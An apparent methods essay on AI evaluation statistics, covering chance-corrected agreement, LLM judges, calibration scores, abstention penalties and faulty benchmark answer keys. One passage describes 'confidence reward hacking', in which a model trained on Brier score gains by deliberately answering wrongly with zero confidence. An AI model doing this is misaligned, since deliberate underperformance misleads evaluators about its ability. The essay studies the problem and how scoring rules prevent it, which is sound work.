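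Many agent tasks have no short answer to compare, so the evaluator can compare only pass/fail marks. In that case, the evaluator should exclude the tasks that a do-nothing agent passes before correcting for chance agreement. The do-nothing agent fails all the remaining tasks, so its κ is undefined instead of 1.

With marks, averaging over pairs of runs and using π gives (*C* − (2*a* − 1)²) / (1 − (2*a* − 1)²), where *C* is outcome consistency and *a* is accuracy. For the three agents on Princeton's leaderboard, this is roughly 0.64, 0.55 and 0.77, from least to most accurate. The least accurate agent no longer looks almost as consistent as the most accurate one. These figures are still biased slightly upward because there are only five runs.

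High repeatability doesn't show that a model can do a task, even after correcting for chance agreement. A program that answered yes/no questions about contracts by saying "yes" whenever the contract had an even number of words and "no" otherwise would give a mix of answers and repeat them exactly. Its κ between runs would be 1, but its accuracy would be about 50% on a test where half the correct answers were "yes".

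### A model's agreement with its own answers

AI developers increasingly have models check their own work, so it matters whether a model agrees with itself. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked each of ten models to produce something with a stated property and then to judge whether the result had it. For example, a model might write a haiku and then judge whether the text is a haiku. The experiment had 12 kinds of test and covered 491 concepts. The scores are corrected for chance, which is 1/2 for yes/no questions.

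Agreement varied widely between tests. Averaged over the models, corrected agreement was 0.89 when a model judged its own valid examples, but −0.08 when a model had to recognise that it had followed an instruction to give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning.

A fixed chance level of 1/2 doesn't prevent a model's tendency to say "yes" from inflating its score. On the tests of valid examples and of reasoning, "yes" counts as the consistent answer, so a model that always said "yes" would score 1. The result for incomplete reasoning shows that the models didn't say "yes" to everything, but a milder tendency could still have raised some scores. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated this tendency from consistency. An evaluator could separate the two by giving the model equal numbers of outputs with and without the property it is asked about, so that always answering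 "yes" earns a corrected score of 0.

Their check on repeated runs also needs to be corrected for chance. They ran 200 of the tests five times each, and on average 92.3% of the runs agreed with the most common result for that test. With five pass/fail runs, the most common result always covers at least three, and coin tosses would average 69% agreement. Correcting for this gives about 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, so the results are still fairly stable.

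Models that agreed with themselves more also reproduced more medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after allowing for the models' accuracy on medical exam questions (*p* = 0.036). This pattern appeared only between models; within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (*p* = 0.66). The comparison therefore rests on ten models, and dropping the incomplete-reasoning test weakened it substantially. This is too little evidence to conclude that consistency causes mistakes, or that a developer should prefer an inconsistent model. It does count against using self-agreement instead of checking answers, because a model will approve its own error if the same misconception affects both its writing and its reviewing.

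### Testing AI judges with item response theory

Agreement figures reflect both the judge's behaviour and the quality of the answers it sees. *Item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing, is meant to separate the two. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) applied it to seven AI judges from 2024 and 2025. Each judge rated the same material using an original prompt and three versions slightly altered with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms.

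Their model gives each rated answer a hidden quality *θ*. The probability that the judge rates it *k* or higher is

1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*θ* − *β*ₖ))).

Here *β*ₖ is the quality at which a rating of at least *k* becomes more likely than not, and *α* is how sharply the ratings respond to quality. Each version of the prompt has its own *α* and *βₖ*, but an answer's quality stays the same across versions, so differences between prompts show up in *α* and *β*ₖ.

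Choi and colleagues then test the judge in two ways. *Prompt consistency* measures how much the spread of quality among answers with the same rating changes from one prompt to another, and they accept up to 10%. *Marginal reliability* is the share of variance in the estimated qualities that doesn't come from estimation error, and they require at least 0.7. A judge that gave every answer the same rating would be unaffected by typos, but its ratings wouldn't show which answers were better. Its marginal reliability would be close to 0, so it would fail the second test.

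None of the seven judges met both standards on all 20 rating criteria. GPT-4o met both on six. No judge met both on any of the six image criteria, where small changes to the prompt mattered most. On a yes/no criterion for whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, every judge's marginal reliability was between 0.34 and 0.53. The judges may have been poor, but we would also expect these values if nearly all the replies were understandable, because there would be few differences to detect.

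More detailed instructions generally made the ratings less sensitive to prompt wording. With detailed instructions and written reasoning, the variation in GPT-4o's ratings of reply naturalness fell from 28% to 1%, although some other judges became less stable when they wrote out their reasoning. Moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised marginal reliability to at least 0.9 on the criteria tested.

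A judge can pass both tests and still reward the wrong thing, such as length, because the model estimates quality from the judge's own ratings. Choi and colleagues therefore also compare the judges with people, partly by measuring the distance between the distribution of qualities estimated from the judge's ratings and the one estimated from human ratings. That distance does not depend on which answer received which rating, so a judge that ranked the answers in reverse order could still match the human distribution. Comparing the ratings answer by answer avoids this problem. The correlation with human ratings was between 0.2 and 0.5 on the text criteria and close to zero on the image criteria, even though the judges' marginal reliability on images was between 0.80 and 0.96.

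## Scoring confidence and abstention so that constant behaviour earns nothing

As the contract program showed, a system that always states its average accuracy as its confidence has no calibration error. Many evaluators therefore also report the Brier score, for which lower is better. Here it is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

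The Brier score depends heavily on how easy the items are. If a system answers 80% of items correctly and always states a confidence of 0.8, its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16. If it answers 95% correctly on an easier test and always states 0.95, its score falls to 0.0475. Some evaluators report 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better, and that figure rises from 0.84 to 0.95. In both cases the system states the same confidence for every answer, which doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

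### Separating information from easy items

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If the confidence never varies, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

The AUROC uses only the order of the confidence values. A system that states 0.6 on every correct answer and 0.5 on every wrong one gets a perfect AUROC of 1, although its numbers would mislead anyone who took them literally. A second measure has to check the numbers themselves. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score has three parts:

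Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute them, the evaluator groups the answers by stated confidence. The calibration part is the squared gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy, averaged over all answers. Resolution is the squared gap between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy *a*, averaged the same way. Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*), which doesn't depend on confidence. A system with constant confidence has only one group. If that confidence equals its accuracy, the first two parts are 0 and its score equals the uncertainty, which is 0.16 at 80% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%.

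The *skill score* removes this effect by comparing the Brier score with that of always stating the average rate:

1 − Brier score / (*a*(1 − *a*)).

The score is 0 for the constant system on both tests, 1 for perfect confidence, and negative for confidence worse than the constant. In the table below, one system states 0.9 confidence on 80 of its 100 answers and gets 72 of them right. It states 0.4 on the other 20 and gets 8 right.

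| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always 0.95 | 95% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 or 0.4 | 80% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 if correct, 0.5 if wrong | 80% | 0.42 | 0.178 | 1 | −0.11 |
| Always 0.99 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | undefined | undefined |

The system whose confidence varies between 0.9 and 0.4 has a much worse Brier score than the one that always states 0.95, even though only the first system's confidence is informative. The system with perfect ranking has negative skill, but its developer could fix that by replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.5 with 0. An evaluator can tell these problems apart by reporting both AUROC and skill, but not from a change in the Brier score alone. For this reason, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models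 Learn When to Abstain?*, warn against attributing a lower Brier score to better calibration.

When every answer is correct, the AUROC has no wrong answers to compare with the correct ones and the skill score divides by zero, so both are undefined, as they are when every answer is wrong. A system whose answers are all correct can also bring its calibration error and Brier score to 0 by always stating full confidence. The evaluator should report the undefined values as undefined and add harder items. Even with 95 correct answers and five wrong ones, the AUROC depends on how those five happen to rank by confidence, so it needs a confidence interval.

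Pooling tests can also create apparent skill. Suppose a system gets 95% on an easy test and 45% on a hard one of the same size, and always gives its average accuracy on the current test as its confidence. Its skill score is 0 on each test. On the pooled results, its AUROC is 0.80 and its skill score is 0.30, because its confidence separates easy items from hard ones. That separation may help a user who asks both kinds of question, but it doesn't show which answers to doubt within either test. Evaluators should compute both measures for each test separately.

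### Forecasting questions that mostly resolve "no"

Many forecasting questions are about whether a notable change will happen by a deadline, and most such changes don't happen in time. If 10 of 100 questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who always says 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09. This looks good beside the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but the forecaster's skill relative to always forecasting the base rate is 0. If half the questions resolve "yes" instead, a forecaster with a worse Brier score of 0.18 has a skill of 0.28. Brier scores from question sets with different base rates are therefore not comparable.

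Finley's tornado forecasts show how the measures differ on real data. Always stating the base rate of 1.8% would have given a Brier score of 0.018. Finley's "yes" and "no" forecasts, treated as probabilities of 100% and 0%, were wrong 95 times in 2,803, which gives a Brier score of 0.034 and a skill of −0.90. But a tornado followed 28% of the "yes" forecasts and 0.9% of the "no" forecasts. Stating those two probabilities instead would have given a Brier score of 0.015 and a skill of 0.14. The forecasts therefore contained useful information, even though treating them as certain made them score worse than the base rate.

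A model's confidence in its answer is a forecast of whether that answer is correct. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked ten models for their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a test so hard that every model got more than half of the questions wrong. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.332 for GPT-5-nano to 0.791 for Gemma-3n-E4B. A model that always stated its average accuracy, *a*, as its confidence would score *a*(1 − *a*), which is at most 0.25. Relative to that baseline, all ten models had a skill score of −0.33 or lower.

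GPT-5-nano had a better Brier score than Gemini 3 Flash (0.485). GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 0.51, compared with 0.89 for Gemini, and lower confidence improves the Brier score on a test that models mostly fail. Gemini was more useful to someone who could discard doubtful answers. When Wang and colleagues dropped each model's least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of the rest, Gemini reached 53% and GPT-5-nano 18%. Part of that gap comes from Gemini's higher accuracy, so this figure, like the Brier score, doesn't measure only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

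The evaluator also has to say where the reference rate comes from. The formula above uses the rate in the test's own results, which is slightly strict because no forecaster could know that rate in advance. If the evaluator instead uses the rate from past questions, and 20% of those resolved "yes" but only 10% of the new ones do, the reference score is 0.10 instead of 0.09. A forecaster who always says 10% then appears to have a skill of 0.10. A positive skill score also doesn't rule out leaked outcomes, since a model that has memorized them will beat any base rate.

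### Wrong answers given with low confidence

A system can get a perfect Brier score of 0, with no calibration error, by answering every question with nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. Its skill score is undefined because every answer is wrong.

This becomes a practical problem when developers use the Brier score to train models. Suppose a model can answer a question correctly 80% of the time. If it does its best and states a confidence of 0.8, it loses 0.16 on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0, it loses nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that it can arise on practical datasets.

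The remedy is to give points for correctness as well. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the squared error is subtracted, a model that is right with probability *p* and states *p* has an expected score of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model gains by answering as well as it can. Tan and colleagues prove that this works only if the squared error is weighted no more heavily than correctness. If the squared error counts double, a question that the model would get right 20% of the time has an expected score of 0.2 − 2 × 0.16, or −0.12, and the model would again score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0.

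### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Many systems are never asked for a confidence figure, so they can express doubt only by *abstention*, or declining to answer. Ordinary accuracy scoring gives no credit for this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why models keep making confident false statements. Such errors begin in early training because some facts appear too rarely to learn, but they persist partly because developers select and tune models on tests that reward guessing.

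If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, an answer with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* points on average. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with invented details.

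To make abstention worthwhile, the evaluator can deduct *L* points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If the evaluator wants answers only when they are more than *t* likely to be correct, setting *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* gives

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3. The examiners' deduction of 1/(*k* − 1) is the special case in which *t* is 1/*k*, the chance that a blind guess is correct.

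Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers for certain and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others.

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that declines every question scores 0 at every penalty. For any other system, the average score per question is the share of questions it answers multiplied by (*r* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), where *r* is its accuracy on the questions it answers. This fraction is the formula for a chance-corrected score, with the threshold *t* in place of the chance level. The score is therefore positive only if *r* is greater than *t*.

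Kalai and colleagues also want the prompt to state the scoring rule. If the penalty for wrong answers is secret, a model can't know how cautious to be, and a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the same researchers tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They used a simple method to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy, the method lowered the scores of all four models tested, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised all four scores, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

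Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself rather than from stating it in the prompt. With an unstated penalty of 1, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule mattered more without the method, raising the score from 0.05 to 0.18. The *Nature* paper also reports that the method helped slightly when the prompt said that errors cost nothing, but there the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the comparison involves a different method.

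### Whether models follow a stated rule

Stating a rule does not guarantee that a model will apply it. The four models in the *Nature* paper (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored lower without the two-answer method than a system that always abstains.

Wang and colleagues found that models barely responded to stated penalties for wrong answers, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 on three tests. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered nearly every question. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

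The experimenters then applied the rule themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved all ten models' average scores at penalties of 10 and above. They conclude that the models had useful confidence signals but did not use them. But all ten scores stayed negative, and the best, GPT-5-nano's, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. Always abstaining scores 0, so on this test discarding answers by stated confidence was no better than discarding all of them.

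A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is following the scoring rule either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on general-knowledge questions. Some prompts contained only the scoring rule, and others also told the model to reply with just its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate.

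| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line changed behaviour far more than the threshold did. At the 75% threshold with the line, the models abstained 91% of the time and scored barely above what always abstaining would earn. Without the line, all 12 models scored below that level. An evaluator who tested only the 75% threshold with the line might have concluded from the abstention rate that the models were being careful.

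Moon also checked individual questions. If a model's confidence in its answer stays the same, it should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. One version made this kind of error on 40% of questions, though the average was 13.5%. The models did little better when the prompt supplied the probability that their answer was correct. On a scale where following the threshold perfectly scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, they averaged 0.037.

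Some models may still take thresholds into account. Moon tested no frontier models, and one larger model, OLMo 2 32B, scored higher at the 75% threshold than it would have by always abstaining. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 followed the threshold fairly well when they were given the probability, but on ordinary questions, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rates by less than four points.

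Developers can apply the threshold outside the model instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability, and kept only answers whose probability was above the threshold. This guarantees that raising the threshold never leads to more answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the correct answers are kept. At the 50% threshold, the method clearly beat the added line when Moon fitted the conversion to the test questions. At 75%, the method scored worse than always abstaining when Moon fitted the conversion to one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about less familiar subjects.

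Terven and colleagues got a similar result with a trained selector, a separate component that decides which of a model's answers to release. On questions like those used in training, the selector released 30.9% of Qwen3-14B's answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A simpler confidence filter released 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On a second dataset, the selector scored higher than the filter but lower than always abstaining.

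An evaluator can check whether a model follows the threshold by running the same questions at three or more thresholds. As the threshold rises, the model should abstain more often and switch few questions from declined to answered. Its accuracy on the questions it answers should exceed the threshold. The evaluator also needs to include always abstaining and always answering as controls, and repeat the test with different wording. When Moon trained a model to abstain according to the threshold, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to over 90%.

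### AA-Omniscience as a worked case

AA-Omniscience is a widely reported test of factual knowledge run by the company Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models work without tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. It says that abstaining is better than being wrong but doesn't give the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. A marking model then classifies each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

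The test has three main measures:

- The *net score* (originally called the Omniscience Index) is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.
- *Accuracy* is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The *hallucination rate* is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that aren't correct, including abstentions and partial answers.

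The net score has a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so a model benefits from answering only when it is more than 50% sure. A system that declines every question gets a net score of 0, an accuracy of 0% and a perfect hallucination rate of 0%. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above 0, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always abstained would have come fourth, but they consider this case rare in practice because even the most reluctant model attempted 42% of the questions.

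At a penalty of 1, a model with more wrong answers than right ones is worse than no model, and the ranking correctly shows that most models in 2025 were in that position. Fourth place for a system that always abstains is therefore less of a flaw than it seems. The hallucination rate is the flawed measure, because it gives this system the best possible value even though the system knows nothing.

Something close to this happened in 2026. In a snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page from before the latest revision, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with one billion parameters, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. The best net score at the time was 44, for GPT-6 Astra. MiniCPM5-1B's net score was −1 when it came out in May, and Artificial Analysis described that score as "earned by abstaining rather than hallucinating" (*OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B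 open-weights model*, 2026). Its hallucination rate and net score together imply an accuracy of about 1% at most.

Artificial Analysis called the model's behaviour the more honest posture, which is a fair defence because a small model that declines to answer is safer to use than one that invents facts. Other models with under two billion parameters scored between −70 and −89 because they answered most questions and got them wrong. But the 1% doesn't show that the model can distinguish questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, since it hardly ever answered.

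The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions and leaves out many that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, at 8%.

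If *a* is accuracy and *h* is the hallucination rate, the net score is 100 × (*a* − *h*(1 − *a*)). Claude Fable 5.2's figures imply a hallucination rate of about 57%, far from the best. The table compares the model with two others and with a system that always declines to answer. The last two columns follow from the published figures, and the last column leaves out partial answers.

| System | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Wrong share of answers given |
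|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| MiniCPM5-2B (original test) | 8% | 22% | −12 | 20 | 72% |
| GPT-5, high effort (original test) | 39% | 81% | −10 | 49 | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | about 57% | 67 | 12 | 13% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that MiniCPM5-2B attempted only 29% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 22%. That rate looks much better than Claude Fable 5.2's 57%, but most of the answers MiniCPM5-2B gave were wrong, compared with about one in eight for Claude Fable 5.2. The two models took different versions of the test, so the comparison shows how the measures behave but not exactly how far apart the models are.

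The hallucination rate behaves this way because it is calculated only over the questions a model fails to answer correctly, which differ between models. Under a penalty of 1, a model that is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time should answer everything, which earns it a net score of 80, the highest it can get. But all its failures are wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 100%. Readers therefore need to see accuracy beside the hallucination rate, and preferably also the share of questions attempted and the share of given answers that were wrong.

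The distinction also affects Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, a much more prominent figure. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. A system that declined every question would get all 5 points for the second part. That isn't negligible at the lower end of the index, where Inkling 2 Mini, a model released in November 2026, scored 20 in total. Using the net score instead, with negative values kept, would give such a system nothing.

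### Choosing the penalty

Every penalty reflects a judgement about how bad an error is. The *Nature* paper acknowledges this, noting that a made-up acronym expansion does less harm than a false weight limit for a lift. A penalty of 1 suits neither case especially well. The size of the penalty can also decide which model scores higher. In the earlier example, the model that answers everything beats the one that declines when unsure if the penalty is below 1/3, and loses if it is above.

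Accuracy with no penalty for errors is the right measure when users need a best guess, provided that the prompt tells the model to guess. A doctor who wants a list of possible diagnoses to test, or a programmer who can check a suggested fix in seconds, loses little from a wrong suggestion and may lose a lot from getting none. Without the instruction to guess, a cautious model gets a low score for abstaining, not for knowing less. On SimpleQA, o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate one.

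Another objection is that real users seldom state a threshold. They expect a system to infer from context that a question about a drug dose needs more care than one about a film, and a test with a stated rule can't measure that judgement. The *Nature* paper concedes that unstated rules are closer to ordinary use, but an evaluator using them has to decide how harmful each error would be. Dividing responses into right, wrong and declined also loses information. "Probably in the autumn" may be more useful than a false date or "I don't know", but all three measures on AA-Omniscience treat a partial answer much like an abstention.

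An evaluator who can't justify one threshold can report the score at several, such as 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and let readers choose the one that fits their use. If the system states its confidence, the evaluator can also average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Multiplying the score at threshold *t* by 1 − *t* makes a correct answer worth 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0. If the evaluator accepts an answer whenever its stated confidence *c* exceeds *t*, a correct answer earns *c* − *c*²/2 on average and a wrong one loses *c*²/2. Over a whole test, the average score is (accuracy − Brier score)/2.

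Tan and colleagues prove that honest confidence still earns the most when the evaluator gives some thresholds more weight than others. Weighting all thresholds equally is also a choice, and an evaluator of medical advice might reasonably ignore every threshold below 90%. A system that answers nonsense with zero confidence gets an average score of 0. But a system that is right 80% of the time and always states 0.8 gets 0.32, almost as much as the 0.34 for the system that varies between 0.9 and 0.4. Nearly all of that credit is for being right, so evaluators still need the skill score to check whether the confidence adds anything.

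## Combining the corrections and reporting the result

After running the controls, an evaluator may have several baselines for one test, a list of exposed items and some questions with doubtful answer keys. Applying every correction can deduct twice for the same fault, and removing items changes what the test measures. The effect of removing items also depends on which ones are removed, because some contribute almost nothing to a comparison between systems.

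### Items that still separate systems

Item response theory, which researchers have used to test AI judges, can also describe how the items in a benchmark behave. Its three-parameter model gives the probability that a system gets an item right as

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the system's ability, and the other three symbols describe the item. The floor *c* is the probability that a system with very little ability gets the item right. The difficulty *b* is the ability at which *P* is halfway between *c* and 1. The slope *a* is how sharply *P* rises around that point. Specialists call *a* the item's discrimination, which is unrelated to stated confidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets *c* to 1/5 for an item with five options. Clues in the options can raise the true floor, and a tempting wrong option can lower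 it.

The *information* in an item measures how much a response to it narrows down a system's ability:

*I* = *a*² × (1 − *P*)/*P* × ((*P* − *c*)/(1 − *c*))².

The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one divided by the square root of the total information from all the items. The table shows the information in one item when *a* is 1.

| Chance that the system passes | Free-form item (*c* = 0) | Four-option item (*c* = 0.25) |
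|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.192 | 0.0005 |
| 40% | 0.240 | 0.060 |
| 68% | 0.218 | 0.155 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Suppose the abilities of the tested systems have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 four-option items that a system passes 68% of the time, we can estimate its ability with a standard error of 0.25. With 100 items that it passes 99% of the time, the standard error is 1.0, as large as the typical difference between systems. Very hard multiple-choice items are even less useful, because most of the correct answers are guesses. Removing an item that every system passes or every system fails can't change the ranking.

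Easy items can still reveal that a later system has become worse, and a stricter passing rule can spread out scores that have bunched near the top. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models simple prompts in families of four. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but they got all four prompts right in only 80.5% to 92.4% of families. Most of the wider spread comes from the rule itself, because if errors were independent, requiring four right answers would turn 96% and 98% into about 85% and 92%.

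Fitting an item response model requires results from many different systems. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that running one model repeatedly reduces noise but doesn't add respondents. The full formula isn't always necessary. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), adding the floor *c* improved the fit on only one of eight safety benchmarks, perhaps because many safety tests have no answer options to guess from.

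### When the answer key is wrong

A wrong key marks a correct answer as an error, which caps scores below 100%. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a system that always answers correctly scores about 95%. Two systems with true error rates of 2% and 4% would score about 93% and 91%. The better system makes half as many mistakes, but its measured error rate is only about a fifth lower.

Faulty items are common even in tests written by experts. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together about 42% of FrontierMath. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but reported in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken as well.

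GPQA Diamond may have reached its false ceiling. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists top scores of 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. First and third place differ by about one and a half of the test's 198 questions. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, an anonymous summary, reports that an independent audit found up to 12% of the questions in GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro were broken. Leading models scored about 98% on the cleaned versions. Removing any question that a model gets wrong raises its score, so the higher scores don't prove that all the removed questions were faulty.

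Item response models can help find wrong keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, analysed the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They first set aside 1,685 items (8%) on which every model that writes text gave the same answer. They then added a fourth parameter, *d*, which is the highest probability of passing that any model can reach. It replaces the 1 in the formula's numerator, giving *c* + (*d* − *c*)/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))). For each item, they compared how well the formula fitted with *d* set to 1 and to 0. If 0 fits better, stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones, which suggests that the key is wrong.

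This method flagged 874 items, of which 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. However, GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong by weighing the judgements of several strong models, so a correct key could be counted as wrong if those models shared a mistake. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key was much simpler and worked nearly as well. Leaving out ambiguous items, 91.5% of the 200 items that this count ranked as most suspicious had wrong keys, compared with 95% for the statistical method.

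When all models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is very likely wrong, but checking for this agreement misses many wrong keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. But this check found only 34 of 85 wrong keys that an earlier expert review had identified.

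Wrong keys also tend to be more common among the hardest items, which is a problem for tests of the strongest models. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that as models improve, the useful items are increasingly the hard ones near the limit of what models can do. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined VQA v2, a set of questions about images, each answered by ten people. For 13% of all questions, at most three of the ten people gave the official answer. Among the questions that every model failed, that share was 53%. An evaluator who keeps only the hardest items without checking them may therefore measure agreement with wrong keys.

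A good audit therefore includes some items that the models got right. In *From Small to Large*, Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 medical questions without seeing any model's answer. Most were questions that the models disagreed on or all failed, but 60 were chosen at random from those that all 12 models had passed. Claude objected to 136 questions, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, upheld 125 of the objections. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except that it separated two tied models. The audit relied on models throughout, so clinicians still need to confirm the faults.

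### What an error-free score shows

A system that makes no errors on 300 items could still have a true error rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so 1% is roughly the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. For *n* items without an error, the limit is about 3/*n*, so showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items. The calculation assumes that the items are independent examples of the questions the claim covers, so running 30 items ten times each is not equivalent to running 300 items.

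Guessable answers make the limit less useful. On the contract test, where "yes" is right nine times in ten, a system that answered "yes" to a tenth of the contracts without reading them would get only 1% of items wrong this way. An error-free run on 300 contracts therefore doesn't rule out that the system left one in ten unread.

A perfect score is suspicious if some of the answer keys are wrong. The system could have matched them by luck, by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote them, or by having seen them. Land and Bikel noticed a similar pattern among reward models, which developers use to score other models' responses during training. One reward model matched 78% of the wrong keys the method had detected, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel consider this consistent with contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark, but can't tell which. Evaluators should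 therefore look at how each model answered the faulty items before discarding them.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gets 780 of 1,000 four-option items right. An audit finds 50 items with defective keys, and a search for memorised answers finds another 190 exposed items. The model matched the key on 30 of the defective items and got 180 of the exposed items right. Removing both groups leaves 760 items, of which 570 are right. A classifier given only the answer options scores 40% on these 760 items.

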